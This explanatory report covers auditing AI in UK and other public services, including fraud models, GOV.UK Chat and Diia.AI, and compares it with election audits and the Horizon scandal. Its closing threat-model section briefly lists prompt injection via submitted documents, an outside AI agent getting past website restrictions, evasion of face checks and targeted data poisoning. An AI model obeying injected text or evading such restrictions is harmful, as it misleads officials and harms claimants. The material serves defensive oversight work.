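# Auditing AI systems in public services and detecting their failures through non-expert oversight

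## The AI systems that public bodies use and the people who check them

Government departments, councils and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score applications for risk of fraud, confirm people's identities, answer questions from the public and summarise case notes. These systems make mistakes, which can delay someone's money or send them to the wrong form. One way to find mistakes is an audit, in which someone independent of those responsible for a system examines it, or how the organisation manages it, against stated criteria. Another is oversight by people without specialist knowledge of AI, such as a caseworker reading a file or a claimant reading a letter. Laws in several countries now require some human oversight, but this does little to help people find errors in parts of the process they cannot see.

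What a person can see of an AI system depends on the kind of system and where it is used in a service. Universal Credit, Britain's monthly benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes, is a useful example because a single claim involves several kinds of automation. The think tank Resolution Foundation (2026) estimated that 8.5 million working-age adults would live in households receiving it by April 2026. Spending on it reached £79.2 billion in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

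### Four kinds of system

A rule-based system is software that applies rules written by people, so anyone with the rules and the facts can work out each result by hand. One example is the monthly Universal Credit calculation, for which legislation sets who is eligible and how to calculate the amount. *You reap what you code* (Mears, 2024) explains that the tax authority supplies employees' earnings directly, and *Universal credit and automated decision making* describes how the software adjusts the payment each month. In a parliamentary answer, *Social Security Benefits* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), a minister confirmed that the department makes some decisions automatically. Although few engineers would call a benefits calculator AI, it matters here because it works alongside systems that are AI and the claimant sees only the combined result.

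A predictive model is a formula or program, fitted to past data, that estimates how likely something is for a person or case. The Department for Work and Pensions uses one on Universal Credit advances, the repayable sums that new claimants can request while they wait for their first payment. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. According to the department's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model takes details of the claim and returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. No statute sets what that probability should be. If the model gives a request a 30% chance of fraud and the claimant turns out to be honest, the estimate may still have been a good one, so the model's estimates can only be judged over many cases.

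A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the launch of one, GOV.UK Chat, in the British government's phone app on 14 May 2026. People ask a question in everyday language and get a reply drawn from about 80,000 pages of official guidance. In the weeks after a quiet release in March, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. The most common subjects were tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

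An agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. Ukraine's agent, Diia.AI, is in open testing. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), residents can type a request for a residency certificate into the government's Diia app and receive the document, and the agent also sends notices of traffic fines with a payment link. Most people so far seem to want advice from it. By March 2026, when it worked only on the web, it had more than 200,000 users and had issued a little over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). An agent can give a bad answer, as any chatbot can, but it can also issue a wrong document or submit an application the resident didn't want.

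Governments are already moving from chatbots that answer questions to systems that carry out tasks. America.gov, the chatbot the US government unveiled in September 2026, only answers questions for now, but Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports plans for it to handle Medicare enrolment and passport applications next year. In Britain, Anthropic, whose models power GOV.UK Chat, is working with the government on an agent for jobseekers.

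### One claim, from application to appeal

A woman who has lost her job might ask GOV.UK Chat what help she can get before she applies. In the trials described in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 90% of answers were accurate, up from 76% in the earliest tests, and the inaccurate ones often dealt with only part of the question. A partial answer is hard for her to spot because she doesn't already know what help is available, and no caseworker is there to check it. Her best protection is to follow the link to the original guidance.

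She then claims online and requests an advance. If the model rates her request as high-risk, it goes to an official, who looks at all the available information and decides whether to pay. The Department for Work and Pensions does not show the official the score or reveal that a model made the referral, and it mixes in a random control group of other requests. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. But it also means that an official who finds nothing wrong and approves the advance corrects a poor referral without knowing that a model made it, and so has nothing to report. The median delay for the claimant is one day longer than for requests that go through automatically.

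During her claim, she writes to her case manager through an online journal. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a second model, which predicts from the words in each message whether the writer may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages first. There are two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). If the model flags a harmless message, staff can tell as soon as they read it, but if it misses one from someone in danger, nobody will notice until a member of staff opens it.

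Next, the calculator sets her award from the earnings employers report. If her old employer reports her last wage twice, an official may see nothing odd about the total, but she has a payslip that shows the correct amount.

A claimant can ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look at a decision again, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. After 13 months she can start a revision only on specific grounds, according to *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group. Many judgments have criticised decision letters that left out basics such as the section of the law behind the decision or the date it took effect. The department tells people when it may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review. But an official makes the final decision on an advance, so the department treats it as a human decision. The claimant has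 the ordinary appeal route, with no separate process for the model, and may never learn that a model picked out her request.

### What each overseer can see

Beyond the caseworker and the claimant stand several people and institutions with some power to check, each with a different view of the service.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Her own circumstances, the payment and the letter | The score, the rules inside the software, other people's cases |
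| Caseworker | The file in one case, and from experience what is normal in the service | Cases that never reach the desk; for advances, the score as well |
| Manager | Delays, workloads and decisions across a team | Whether the cases that nobody questioned were right |
| Internal auditor, who works for the department but outside the team responsible | Records, controls and staff, on request | Anything the department never recorded |
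| Supreme audit institution, the independent national body that audits government | Accounts, and error rates across a whole service | The cause of each individual error |
| Inspectorate or other supervisory body | Material it obtains on visits, some of it unpublished | Matters outside its remit |
| Ombudsman, who investigates complaints independently | The full history of a complaint | People who never complain |
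| Court or tribunal | The evidence and the law in the case before it | Errors that nobody brings to it |

The National Audit Office, Britain's supreme audit institution, perhaps has the widest view. It audits accounts that rely on the department's sampled estimates of fraud and error, and 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26 was open to that sampling. The estimates put official error, meaning mistakes by public bodies rather than claimants, at £1.1 billion overpaid and £1.2 billion underpaid. Errors are therefore plentiful, but the estimates do not distinguish software faults from staff mistakes. When claimants misreport income from other benefits, the department sometimes records claimant error even though its own files show what they receive. The auditors would call that official error. Failures to take account of income from other benefits cost an estimated £62 million in overpayments.

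The advances model shows how much reviewers can learn by looking across many cases. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the results of the department's own fairness assessment. The model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, yet those referrals were less likely to prove correct. It was also more likely to refer people who were not UK nationals, though officials then rejected their requests at the same rate as those of UK nationals. No caseworker could have noticed either pattern by reviewing files one at a time. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that even the analysts could fully measure. The department committed to retraining the model.

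The IMA (2026), a supervisory body that monitors the rights of European citizens living in the UK, also looked at this model. It visited the department and came away assured that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. Both findings can be true, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still refer more foreign nationals if other details of their claims tend to differ. When an overseer is said to have "checked for bias", it helps to ask whether they examined the inputs or counted the outcomes.

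### Isolated errors, systematic errors and bad specifications

An isolated error affects one case, such as when an official mistypes a rent figure. A systematic error recurs across many cases for the same reason, and can happen without a computer. According to a summary of evidence to MPs in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), the department has acknowledged that its guidance to staff on fluctuating earnings had been wrong since 2015, affecting about 26,000 people. An official who followed that guidance would have reached the wrong answer each time, and a colleague checking the work against the same guidance would have approved it.

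Language models make it harder to tell a single underlying fault from isolated errors. The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) points out that Diia.AI's replies may vary with the wording and context of a request. One weakness can therefore look like several unrelated errors because people phrase their questions differently.

Systems also fail in two ways that call for different checks. One is by breaking the specification, which is the statement of what a system should do. Suppose a benefits calculator is specified to reduce an award by 55p for each pound of earnings above an allowance, but the program deducts 65p. A tester can prove the error with the rules and a pocket calculator.

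Suppose the program does exactly what its specification requires, which is to count every wage that arrives within a monthly assessment period. A claimant's period runs from the 30th of one month to the 29th of the next, and her employer pays on the 30th. In May 2026 the 30th is a Saturday, so the wage arrives on Friday the 29th. The period that began on 30 April now contains two wages and the following one contains none. Her award drops, perhaps to nothing, and then jumps, though she earns the same every month. The program would pass every test against the specification, because the fault is in the specification itself. The claimant, or an adviser who meets several people with the same complaint, is best placed to notice. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) has a heading on how monthly pay interacts with Universal Credit, and Mears argues that better design would have avoided breaches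 of the rule of law in the benefit.

### Counting errors

To measure how often a system is wrong, people need to compare its output with reference answers, which are established independently of the system. For a benefits calculation, a careful calculation by hand can serve as the reference answer. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service uses subject experts and automated tools, and counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app trial. This method cannot detect errors in the guidance itself, because an answer that faithfully repeats them still counts as accurate.

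Models that detect fraud are harder to evaluate. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that its advances model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group, based on officials' decisions in each group. Officials can refuse honest claimants or pay dishonest ones, though hiding the model's score from them prevents it from influencing the decisions used to evaluate it. The record also omits the two rejection rates behind the ratio. If officials rejected 2% of control requests, they would still accept 94% of the requests flagged by a model three times as effective. If they rejected 20% of control requests, they would accept 40% of those flagged.

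The people who check outputs also make errors. A miss is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that the checker rejects. In the invented example below, a caseworker reviews 100 outputs without seeing the reference answers, which show that 90 are correct and 10 are wrong.

| | Caseworker passes it | Caseworker rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 81 | 9 (false alarms) | 90 |
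| Output is wrong | 4 (misses) | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The caseworker judged 87 of the 100 outputs correctly. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would have scored 90 but caught no errors, so overall agreement is a poor measure of a check. Two more useful measures are the share of wrong outputs the caseworker caught (6 of 10) and the share of rejections that were mistaken (9 of 15). Both measures describe the person's check, not the model's flag. For example, a model that flags an honest claimant has produced a wrong output, and an official who pays her anyway has caught it.

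Establishing a reference answer often takes more knowledge of the service than of AI. Non-expert overseers are non-experts only in AI. A caseworker with years of experience handling claims may see at a glance that an award makes no sense for a seasonal worker, where a machine-learning specialist would have to look up the rules. People outside the service can also contribute. In November 2024 the innovation foundation Nesta asked people from earthquake-hit communities in Antakya, Turkey, to review an AI tool that humanitarian organisations use to assess damaged buildings. Nesta's *Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight* reports that participants needed no technical background to give meaningful feedback. However, Nesta was reporting on its own method, and the exercise gathered views on acceptable risks and safeguards, which is a different task from spotting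 a building that the tool had wrongly marked as sound.

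## How verifying AI differs from verifying other public technology

A caseworker can check a benefit award with the rules and a calculator, and an election official can check a vote count by recounting the paper ballots. Neither needs to understand the software. A fraud score or a chatbot's answer is harder to check, and complexity is only part of the reason. Appel and Stark note in *Evidence-Based Elections* that a voting machine runs millions of lines of code with thousands of bugs, some of which let an attacker replace the vote-counting program. People can still verify an election because the paper ballots provide the evidence they need outside the machine.

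Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also separate auditing a system from explaining it. They define a system as auditable if independent people can evaluate it systematically against set standards, which may be possible even when nobody can explain how it works inside. Auditors depend more on documents, logs and traceable data than on explanations, and for AI these records are often poor. Developers tend to regard documentation as optional, and auditors lack standard tools and measures for AI like those they use for company accounts or conventional software.

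### Five conditions for checking a technology

A written specification defines what counts as an error. If a system behaves repeatably, the same input gives the same output, so a tester who finds a fault can show it to someone else. With a reference answer, the checker has something to compare the output against. If the system stays stable between checks, the results of a test in March still apply to the system people use in June.

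The remaining condition is a record of what happened that the machine did not make and cannot alter. Calculating an award by hand gives a reference answer, but that answer is correct only if the earnings on file are right, which a payslip can confirm. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* cites a draft American voting standard that defines an audit as verifying that records from different processes agree. Agreement between two records proves very little if the same program produced both.

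Public technologies differ widely on these conditions. The grades below are rough and assume a typical system of each kind.

| Technology | Written specification | Repeatable behaviour | Reference answer | Record independent of the machine | Stability between checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machine that scans hand-marked ballots | Strong: published rules define which marks count | Strong: a clear mark gets the same reading each time, though a faint one may not | Strong: people can count the ballots | Strong: the voter made it | Partial: staff load new files for every election |
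| Benefit-calculation software | Strong: legislation sets the amount | Strong: the same facts give the same award | Strong: a calculation by hand | Partial: payslips and tenancy agreements exist, but often only the claimant has them | Partial: rates and rules change, mostly on known dates |
| Predictive model | Partial: the department defines what to predict, but no rule sets the right score for a person | Strong: the same details give the same score until someone changes the model | Weak for one person, partial over many | Partial: later outcomes, if the score did not influence them | Partial: staff retrain the model, and claimants' circumstances shift |
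| Language model | Weak: standards can describe a good answer but cannot list them all | Weak: replies can vary with wording, context and chance | Partial: experts can mark an answer against its source | Partial: the original document or recording, if someone keeps it | Weak: a supplier can change the model without telling the department |
| Agent | Weak: a goal and some limits, with many possible routes | Weak: each action changes the situation for the next | Partial: often clear for the final result, less so for the steps | Partial: registers and payment ledgers, if the agent cannot edit them | Weak: the model, its tools and the websites it uses can all change |

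Benefit software does well in most columns, though its specification can be wrong, as in Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme. A predictive model's repeatability can also be falsely reassuring. A tester can put the same advance request through the Department for Work and Pensions' model twice and get the same probability without learning whether it is sensible. A published formula, such as the one behind the reoffending score OxRec, lets a checker confirm the arithmetic but not whether the result is sensible.

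Agents are hard to test more than once on the same case. After an agent submits an application, the tester cannot rerun the case because the application already exists. To repeat the test, she needs a practice copy of the service, which may not behave like the real one.

### Software independence

The case for paper ballots rests on software independence, a principle from Rivest and Wack (2006), *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. They call a system software-independent if no hidden fault in its program could alter the result without people being able to find out. The software may still fail, but the failure must leave a trace that people can find. Rivest (2008), in a paper of the same title, gives the example of optical scanning, in which a machine reads paper ballots.

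Officials cannot independently check the count from a paperless touchscreen voting machine. The voter touches a name, the program adds one to a counter, and the machine prints its totals when the polls close. If the program falsifies the count, the printout repeats the false figure. When voters mark paper ballots by hand, officials can check the scanners' count against the ballots. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, which had 2.4 million votes, the scanners agreed with the hand recount to 99.99%.

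Some touchscreen machines print a ballot for the voter to check. This is software-independent in principle, because a voter could spot a wrong name, but few voters do. Appel and Stark cite an experiment in which researchers had machines change one vote on every printed ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed. In a real election in Tennessee in 2018, researchers found that 47% of voters did not inspect their printed ballots. The rest looked at theirs, which covered 18 contests, for an average of 3.9 seconds.

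Suppose a hacked voting machine changes 5% of the votes in one contest and 7% of the affected voters notice. The machine still steals 4.65% of the votes. About one voter in 285 complains, but none can prove they didn't press the wrong name, and officials are unlikely to rerun an election on their word.

For this reason Appel and Stark want a voting system to be contestable and defensible as well as software independent. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the result, it can produce public evidence that the result is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct result is right. A benefit award letter has much the same weakness as the printed ballot. The claimant can check it, but she may not read it closely, and if she is the only one to complain, the department may conclude that she is mistaken.

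### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit is a recount that stops early if the evidence for the reported result is strong enough. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. With a limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of correction, whether it came from a bug, a mistake in setting up the machines or a deliberate attack. In the version that compares individual ballots:

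1. Officials keep the ballots secure and write an inventory, such as "box 1 holds 301 ballots", without relying on the voting machines to count the paper. They also check the seals, the custody logs and the number of ballots against the number of voters.
2. They publish the results and commit themselves to the machine's reading of every ballot. Auditors check that these readings add up to the published totals.
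3. Someone rolls dice in public to start the random selection. Because nobody knows the sample beforehand, nobody can cheat only in the places that the auditors will skip.
4. Auditors fetch each selected ballot, read it by eye and compare it with the machine's reading.
5. They stop if the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise they draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result if the two differ.

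Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 55,000 votes for Ahmed and 45,000 for Brown. The margin is 10,000 votes, or 10% of the ballots. For a 5% risk limit, Appel and Stark's approximate formula is 7 divided by the margin, so people would need to read 7 ÷ 0.10 = 70 ballots. At their estimate of about two minutes a ballot, this takes less than two and a half hours.

A rough calculation shows why so few ballots are enough. If Ahmed did not win, the machines must have overstated her lead by at least 10,000 votes. Each Brown vote misread as hers widens the gap by two, so the machines must have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%. A ballot drawn at random then has at most a 95% chance of being one they read correctly, and the chance that 70 draws all miss the misread ballots is at most 0.95 to the power of 70, or about 2.8%. By this calculation, 59 ballots without an error would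 be just enough. The formula requires more, partly so that auditors can continue sampling after a stray error instead of going straight to a full count.

The size of the electorate hardly matters. With ten million ballots and the same percentage margin, the formula still gives 70.

Lindeman and Stark (2012) give a formula for a looser risk limit of 10%. With it, auditors of the same contest need to check 48 ballots if they find no errors. If the machine overlooked a vote for Brown on one of those ballots, they need to check 14 more. If it gave one of Brown's votes to Ahmed, they need to check 70 more, because a working machine should almost never do that.

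Auditors can use samples this small only if they have the machine's reading of each ballot. If the machine reports only totals, they have to sample the paper ballots and see whether Ahmed leads, and the expected sample rises from 48 ballots to 480. Checking whole batches takes even more work. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, but Stark (2023) estimates that a method based on individual cards would have needed about 1,300. Likewise, a department that stores each AI output with its case will learn more from every case it checks than one that keeps only monthly totals.

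The method cannot work without trustworthy paper ballots. If someone has tampered with the ballots, or a hacked machine printed them, auditors may confirm a false result or overturn a correct one. Appel and Stark call an audit of records that voters had no chance to check "security theater".

### What could serve as the paper ballot

In a benefit decision, the closest equivalent to a paper ballot is the original evidence for the award, such as the payslip, tenancy agreement and bank statement, kept as the claimant supplied them. An auditor could select awards at random, recalculate each one from these documents and compare the result with the software's. The auditor could not rely on the earnings already in the department's system, because a wage reported twice would make both calculations wrong.

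An election audit is also easier because it only has to establish who won, and a few misread ballots don't change that when the margin is wide. A wrong benefit award matters to the person who receives it. If an auditor checks 59 random awards and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all awards are wrong. To be as confident that fewer than one in a thousand are wrong, she would need to check nearly 3,000 without finding an error. Even one error per thousand awards would mean 1,400 mistakes in a year's Universal Credit advances.

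A risk score can't be checked on the day the model produces it, the way a vote count can be checked against paper ballots. It can only be checked later, using the outcomes of many cases. If the scores are accurate, about 300 of every 1,000 requests scored at 30% should turn out to be fraudulent, and somebody has to establish which ones. The decisions that officials make on advances without seeing the score can partly substitute for this evidence, but those decisions can be wrong.

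Whether an auditor can check a language model's work against an independent record depends on the task. An auditor can compare an AI-written summary of an interview with the recording, if nobody has deleted the recording to protect privacy or save space. For an agent that issues certificates, the register of certificates can show what the agent did, if separate software maintains it. The agent's own description of its actions is no better evidence than a paperless voting machine's printout of its own totals. A department has to decide which records to keep before the system goes into use, because it may be unable to recreate them afterwards.

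### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Conventional software can go unverified too. In 1999 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon for the subpostmasters who ran its branches. When a branch's cash fell short of the figure in Horizon, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible and often prosecuted them. More than 700 were convicted between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The Post Office knew that Horizon had faults that a subpostmaster could not see, and did not tell the people it prosecuted.

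Horizon should have been easy to check, because bookkeeping has clear rules and the cash in the till was a record independent of the system. But such a record is little use to someone who cannot get others to accept it as evidence against the system. The Post Office treated a mismatch between the two as evidence against the subpostmaster, when it could equally have been evidence against Horizon. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an article by a member of the House of Lords, describes defendants who had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. The Post Office had access to the system through its supplier, Fujitsu, but had no matching duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

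Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the High Court did not find Horizon unreliable until 2019. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving their case. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the remaining convictions.

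The law of evidence in England and Wales helped the Post Office. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant can challenge this presumption, but the evidence she needs is usually inside the other side's system.

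The presumption still appears to be in force. In May 2022 a minister answered that the government had no plans to review it (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). A new government asked for views in January 2025 through *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 the web page for that exercise still listed it as closed and showed no outcome.

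Peers tried to act faster. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 in February 2026 and withdrew it after the debate. The same month a minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports. When the bill returned in March, peers discussed a change through court rules. One complained that the change would leave the legal presumption on computer evidence in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix", according to Parallel Parliament.

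There are reasons for caution about a full repeal. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice warned that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked correctly, since fraud trials can involve thousands of digital documents and many rape cases rely on digital evidence. It suggested that the law might treat text messages differently from evidence generated by software. It also blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no rule about computers would fully prevent. That is fair, but a duty to show that Horizon worked would have given defendants a reason to ask for its fault records.

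Restoring the old rule would solve only part of the problem for AI. Probable Futures, a group of researchers who responded to the government's call, argue that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for probabilistic systems. A face-matching system can pick out the wrong man while working as its makers intended, because they expected it to be wrong some of the time. A court would learn more by asking how often the system is wrong on images like the one in the case than by asking whether it was working properly.

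### Proving which model ran

Cryptography offers another kind of evidence. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed that public bodies use it to show, without publishing the rule they used, that they applied the same rule to everyone and chose it before they knew whom it would affect.

A department first commits to a model by putting it, together with a secret random number, through a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishing the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the model, and the department cannot in practice find another model that produces the same string. If a court later orders the department to hand over the model, an expert can confirm that it is the original one.

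The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an advance, the department would commit to its model in January and to the details of each claim as they arrived. It would then attach a proof to every score, showing that the January model produces that score from those details. An ombudsman could check the proof by running a short program, without seeing the model. If the department had used a harsher model on one claimant, or its supplier had quietly replaced the model in March, the department could not have produced a valid proof.

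These proofs take far more computing than the original calculation, though researchers have extended them to language models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The proof took under 15 minutes to generate and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is too slow for a chatbot to prove each reply before sending it, but a department could keep its records and produce proofs for a random sample when an auditor asked.

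Such a proof can show only that the department ran the stated model on the stated details. The model may still be inaccurate, and the details may be false. Appel and Stark raise a similar objection to internet voting: a hacked phone can encrypt a vote for the wrong candidate, and the cryptography will then protect the wrong vote. A proof that a branch was running the official version of Horizon would not have helped a subpostmaster if the official version contained the bug.

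A department could also prove that a model does not take nationality as an input, but like the IMA's visit, this would leave the outcomes unexamined. Most claimants also could not check the proof themselves and would have to trust an expert or a program, whereas anyone who can read a ballot can help with a recount.

### What testers can do with AI

Voting machines and calculators are a demanding standard for AI systems. In many services the realistic alternative to an AI system is an official, who is also hard to verify. Nobody can test a caseworker by giving her the same claim a thousand times with one detail changed, because she would notice, remember her earlier answer and get tired. She might also be more careful because someone was watching.

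A tester can do this with a predictive model by raising a claimant's rent £10 at a time until the score crosses the line for referral, or by giving two invented claimants the same history and different postcodes. The tester can repeat these checks after each retraining and compare the results. If the Department for Work and Pensions' faulty guidance on fluctuating earnings had been a program, a few dozen test cases with answers worked out from the law might have exposed the error much sooner.

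Repetition also helps in testing language models, because their replies to the same question vary. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong reply to a certain question 3% of the time. A tester who asks once has a 97% chance of missing the problem, but one who asks 100 times has only about a 5% chance, by the same arithmetic that makes 70 ballots enough. The tester still needs a reference answer to recognise a bad reply, because a model that gives the same wrong answer all 100 times will look consistent.

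The results apply only to the system he tested and to cases like the ones he tried. Invented claims tend to be tidier than real ones, with no missing payslips or half-finished sentences. The supplier may also have given him a different version from the one claimants use. A published commitment could settle that doubt, if the department also proved that the version in service matched it.

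## What can make a public-sector AI system fail

A threat model helps testers choose which failures to look for. It lists who or what could make a system fail, how, and what signs somebody might notice. Security specialists usually list attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the American standards institute NIST, leaves out design flaws that make a system inaccurate when nobody is attacking it. A department that pays benefits has to list accidents as well as attacks, because either can stop someone's payments.

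Most of the threats have a counterpart in a conventional government database or calculation program, though the AI version is often harder to spot.

| Who or what causes the failure | Route | Sign | Conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change in the population or the period | The model applies patterns from old claims to people or conditions that differ | A growing share of referrals prove mistaken | Last year's benefit rates, which anyone can compare with the published ones |
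| Staff who stretch a system's purpose | A score meant for one decision feeds another | Decision notes cite the score for something its documents never mention | An annual income figure that sets a monthly award |
| A language model that fabricates text | It produces a plausible statement that has no source | Nothing in the file or recording supports the statement | A typing error or an empty field |
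| A supplier that updates its model | A new version replaces the old one under the same name | Answers to saved test questions change | A software update that alters a calculation |
| Claimants who learn what the system rewards | They shape their answers, documents or photographs to suit it | Fraud rises among requests with low scores | Earnings declared just under a published limit |
| Someone who corrupts the training data | False examples distort later predictions | Errors in one narrow type of case, or no visible sign | Someone edits a record |
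| The author of a submitted document | A language model follows text in the document as an instruction (prompt injection) | A summary that doesn't match the document, or an action nobody requested | SQL injection |
| A supplier that overstates results | The department buys or relies on a system that is worse than promised | Results in service fall short of the sales claims | The same, though a buyer can check a calculation by hand |
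| Staff who use unapproved tools | Case details go to an outside chatbot and its text comes back into the file | Notes in an unfamiliar style, with no record of how they arose | A private spreadsheet |
| Managers who press for speed | Staff accept outputs without reading the evidence | Very short reviews and few corrections | Staff who sign off printouts unread |
| An AI agent from outside the service | It gets past the restrictions on a government website | Unusual requests in the server's log | A human hacker |

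### Failures without an attacker

A predictive model works well only if the people it scores resemble the people in its training data. Suppose a fraud model flags 80% of fraudulent requests and 5% of honest ones. When the department built it, 10% of requests were fraudulent. Out of 1,000 requests, the model flagged 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so 64% of its flags were right. Then the police break up a gang, and fraud falls to 2% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the model now flags 16 of the 20 fraudulent ones and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only about 25% of its flags are right and the rest delay honest people, even though the software has not changed.

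Using a model in a different city can have the same effect as using it at a later date. An out-of-date calculation program is much easier to catch than an out-of-date model. If it still uses last April's rates, those rates have a date on them, and anyone can work out the size of the error.

A model can also be good enough for one job and not for another. The Department for Work and Pensions' model for journal messages only sets the order in which staff read them, so someone in danger whose message it misses waits longer for a reply. If a manager then stopped welfare calls to claimants whose messages the model hadn't flagged, that person would get no call at all. The model would be as accurate as before, but the department had accepted that level of accuracy when a miss only delayed a reply.

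Language models can make up facts, an error that databases rarely produce. A model builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation, and it produces true and false statements by the same process. In a summary of a benefits interview, it might write that the claimant confirmed she had no savings, because people in such interviews often do, although nobody asked her. In a database, the savings field would have stayed empty, prompting an official to ask, but an official who reads the summary may assume that a colleague already asked her.

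### Supplier updates

A department that rents a language model over the internet sends each question to the supplier's computers. The supplier can retrain the model, replace it with a cheaper one, or change the standing instructions and filters around it. None of this changes the department's own software, so the department's change log may have no entry for the day the answers changed.

A department that tests a new version of its system can still miss new errors if it looks only at the total score. Suppose it keeps 200 questions with reference answers, and the old version got 180 right while the new one gets 182. The new version may have corrected 14 answers but got 12 wrong that used to be right. If all 12 concern benefits for carers, the service has become worse for carers despite the higher score.

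Updates to a language model are harder to test than updates to a calculation program. When a calculation program is updated, testers rerun old cases and expect every award that the change shouldn't affect to match to the penny, so one unexplained difference is enough to report a fault. A language model's wording can vary even without an update, so someone who knows the service has to decide which differences matter.

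A contract can help by naming a fixed version and requiring notice of changes, with time to test before the switch. This usually only postpones the problem, since suppliers eventually retire old versions. Storing the version with every output also helps. If offices across the country start correcting the same kind of mistake in the same week, an auditor can then check whether a new version arrived just before.

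### Claimants who learn what the system rewards

Fraudsters have tried on a large scale to fool AI checks that protect public money. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, an identity company whose face recognition several American state workforce agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks, showed images or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure covers only attempts that the company caught, so it excludes any that succeeded.

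Attackers can fool a model without seeing inside it. In research settings, people who could only submit examples and look at the results have done so with fewer than 1,000 tries. One claimant can't request an advance 1,000 times, but an organised group can pool what its members learn. Attackers may also need little sophistication. Researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fake websites had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring.

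Honest people also adapt to how a system works. If claimants discover that certain words get a faster reply to a journal message, many will use them, and advisers may recommend them. The urgent queue then fills with ordinary questions, and someone in real danger has to wait behind them.

People also adjust to the published rules in a calculation program, for example by working fewer hours to stay under an earnings limit. That changes something the law makes relevant, whereas rewording a message changes only the claimant's score. Keeping the model secret slows people from learning which wording lowers their score, but it also makes it harder for honest claimants to challenge a result. A better approach is to detect the problem by having officials examine a random selection of requests regardless of score, as the department does with advances. If fraud rises among requests that the model rated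 as safe, people have probably learned how to get a low score.

### Corrupted training data

In the simplest form of data poisoning, an attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, such as marking fraudulent claims as honest. The attacker may have to corrupt a large share of the data to ruin the whole model, and the damage then shows in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack is harder to see because it changes the result for only a few chosen cases. If it let 20 fraudulent requests through in a year with 1.4 million advances, the model's overall accuracy would fall by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

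Attackers can exploit regular retraining. Vassilev and colleagues note that operators of industrial plants often retrain their security systems on readings from daily operation, so an attacker who feeds in false readings can hide a later attack. A benefits model has a similar weakness if the department retrains it on officials' past decisions. A corrupt official who clears accomplices' claims would make the next version rate similar claims as safe.

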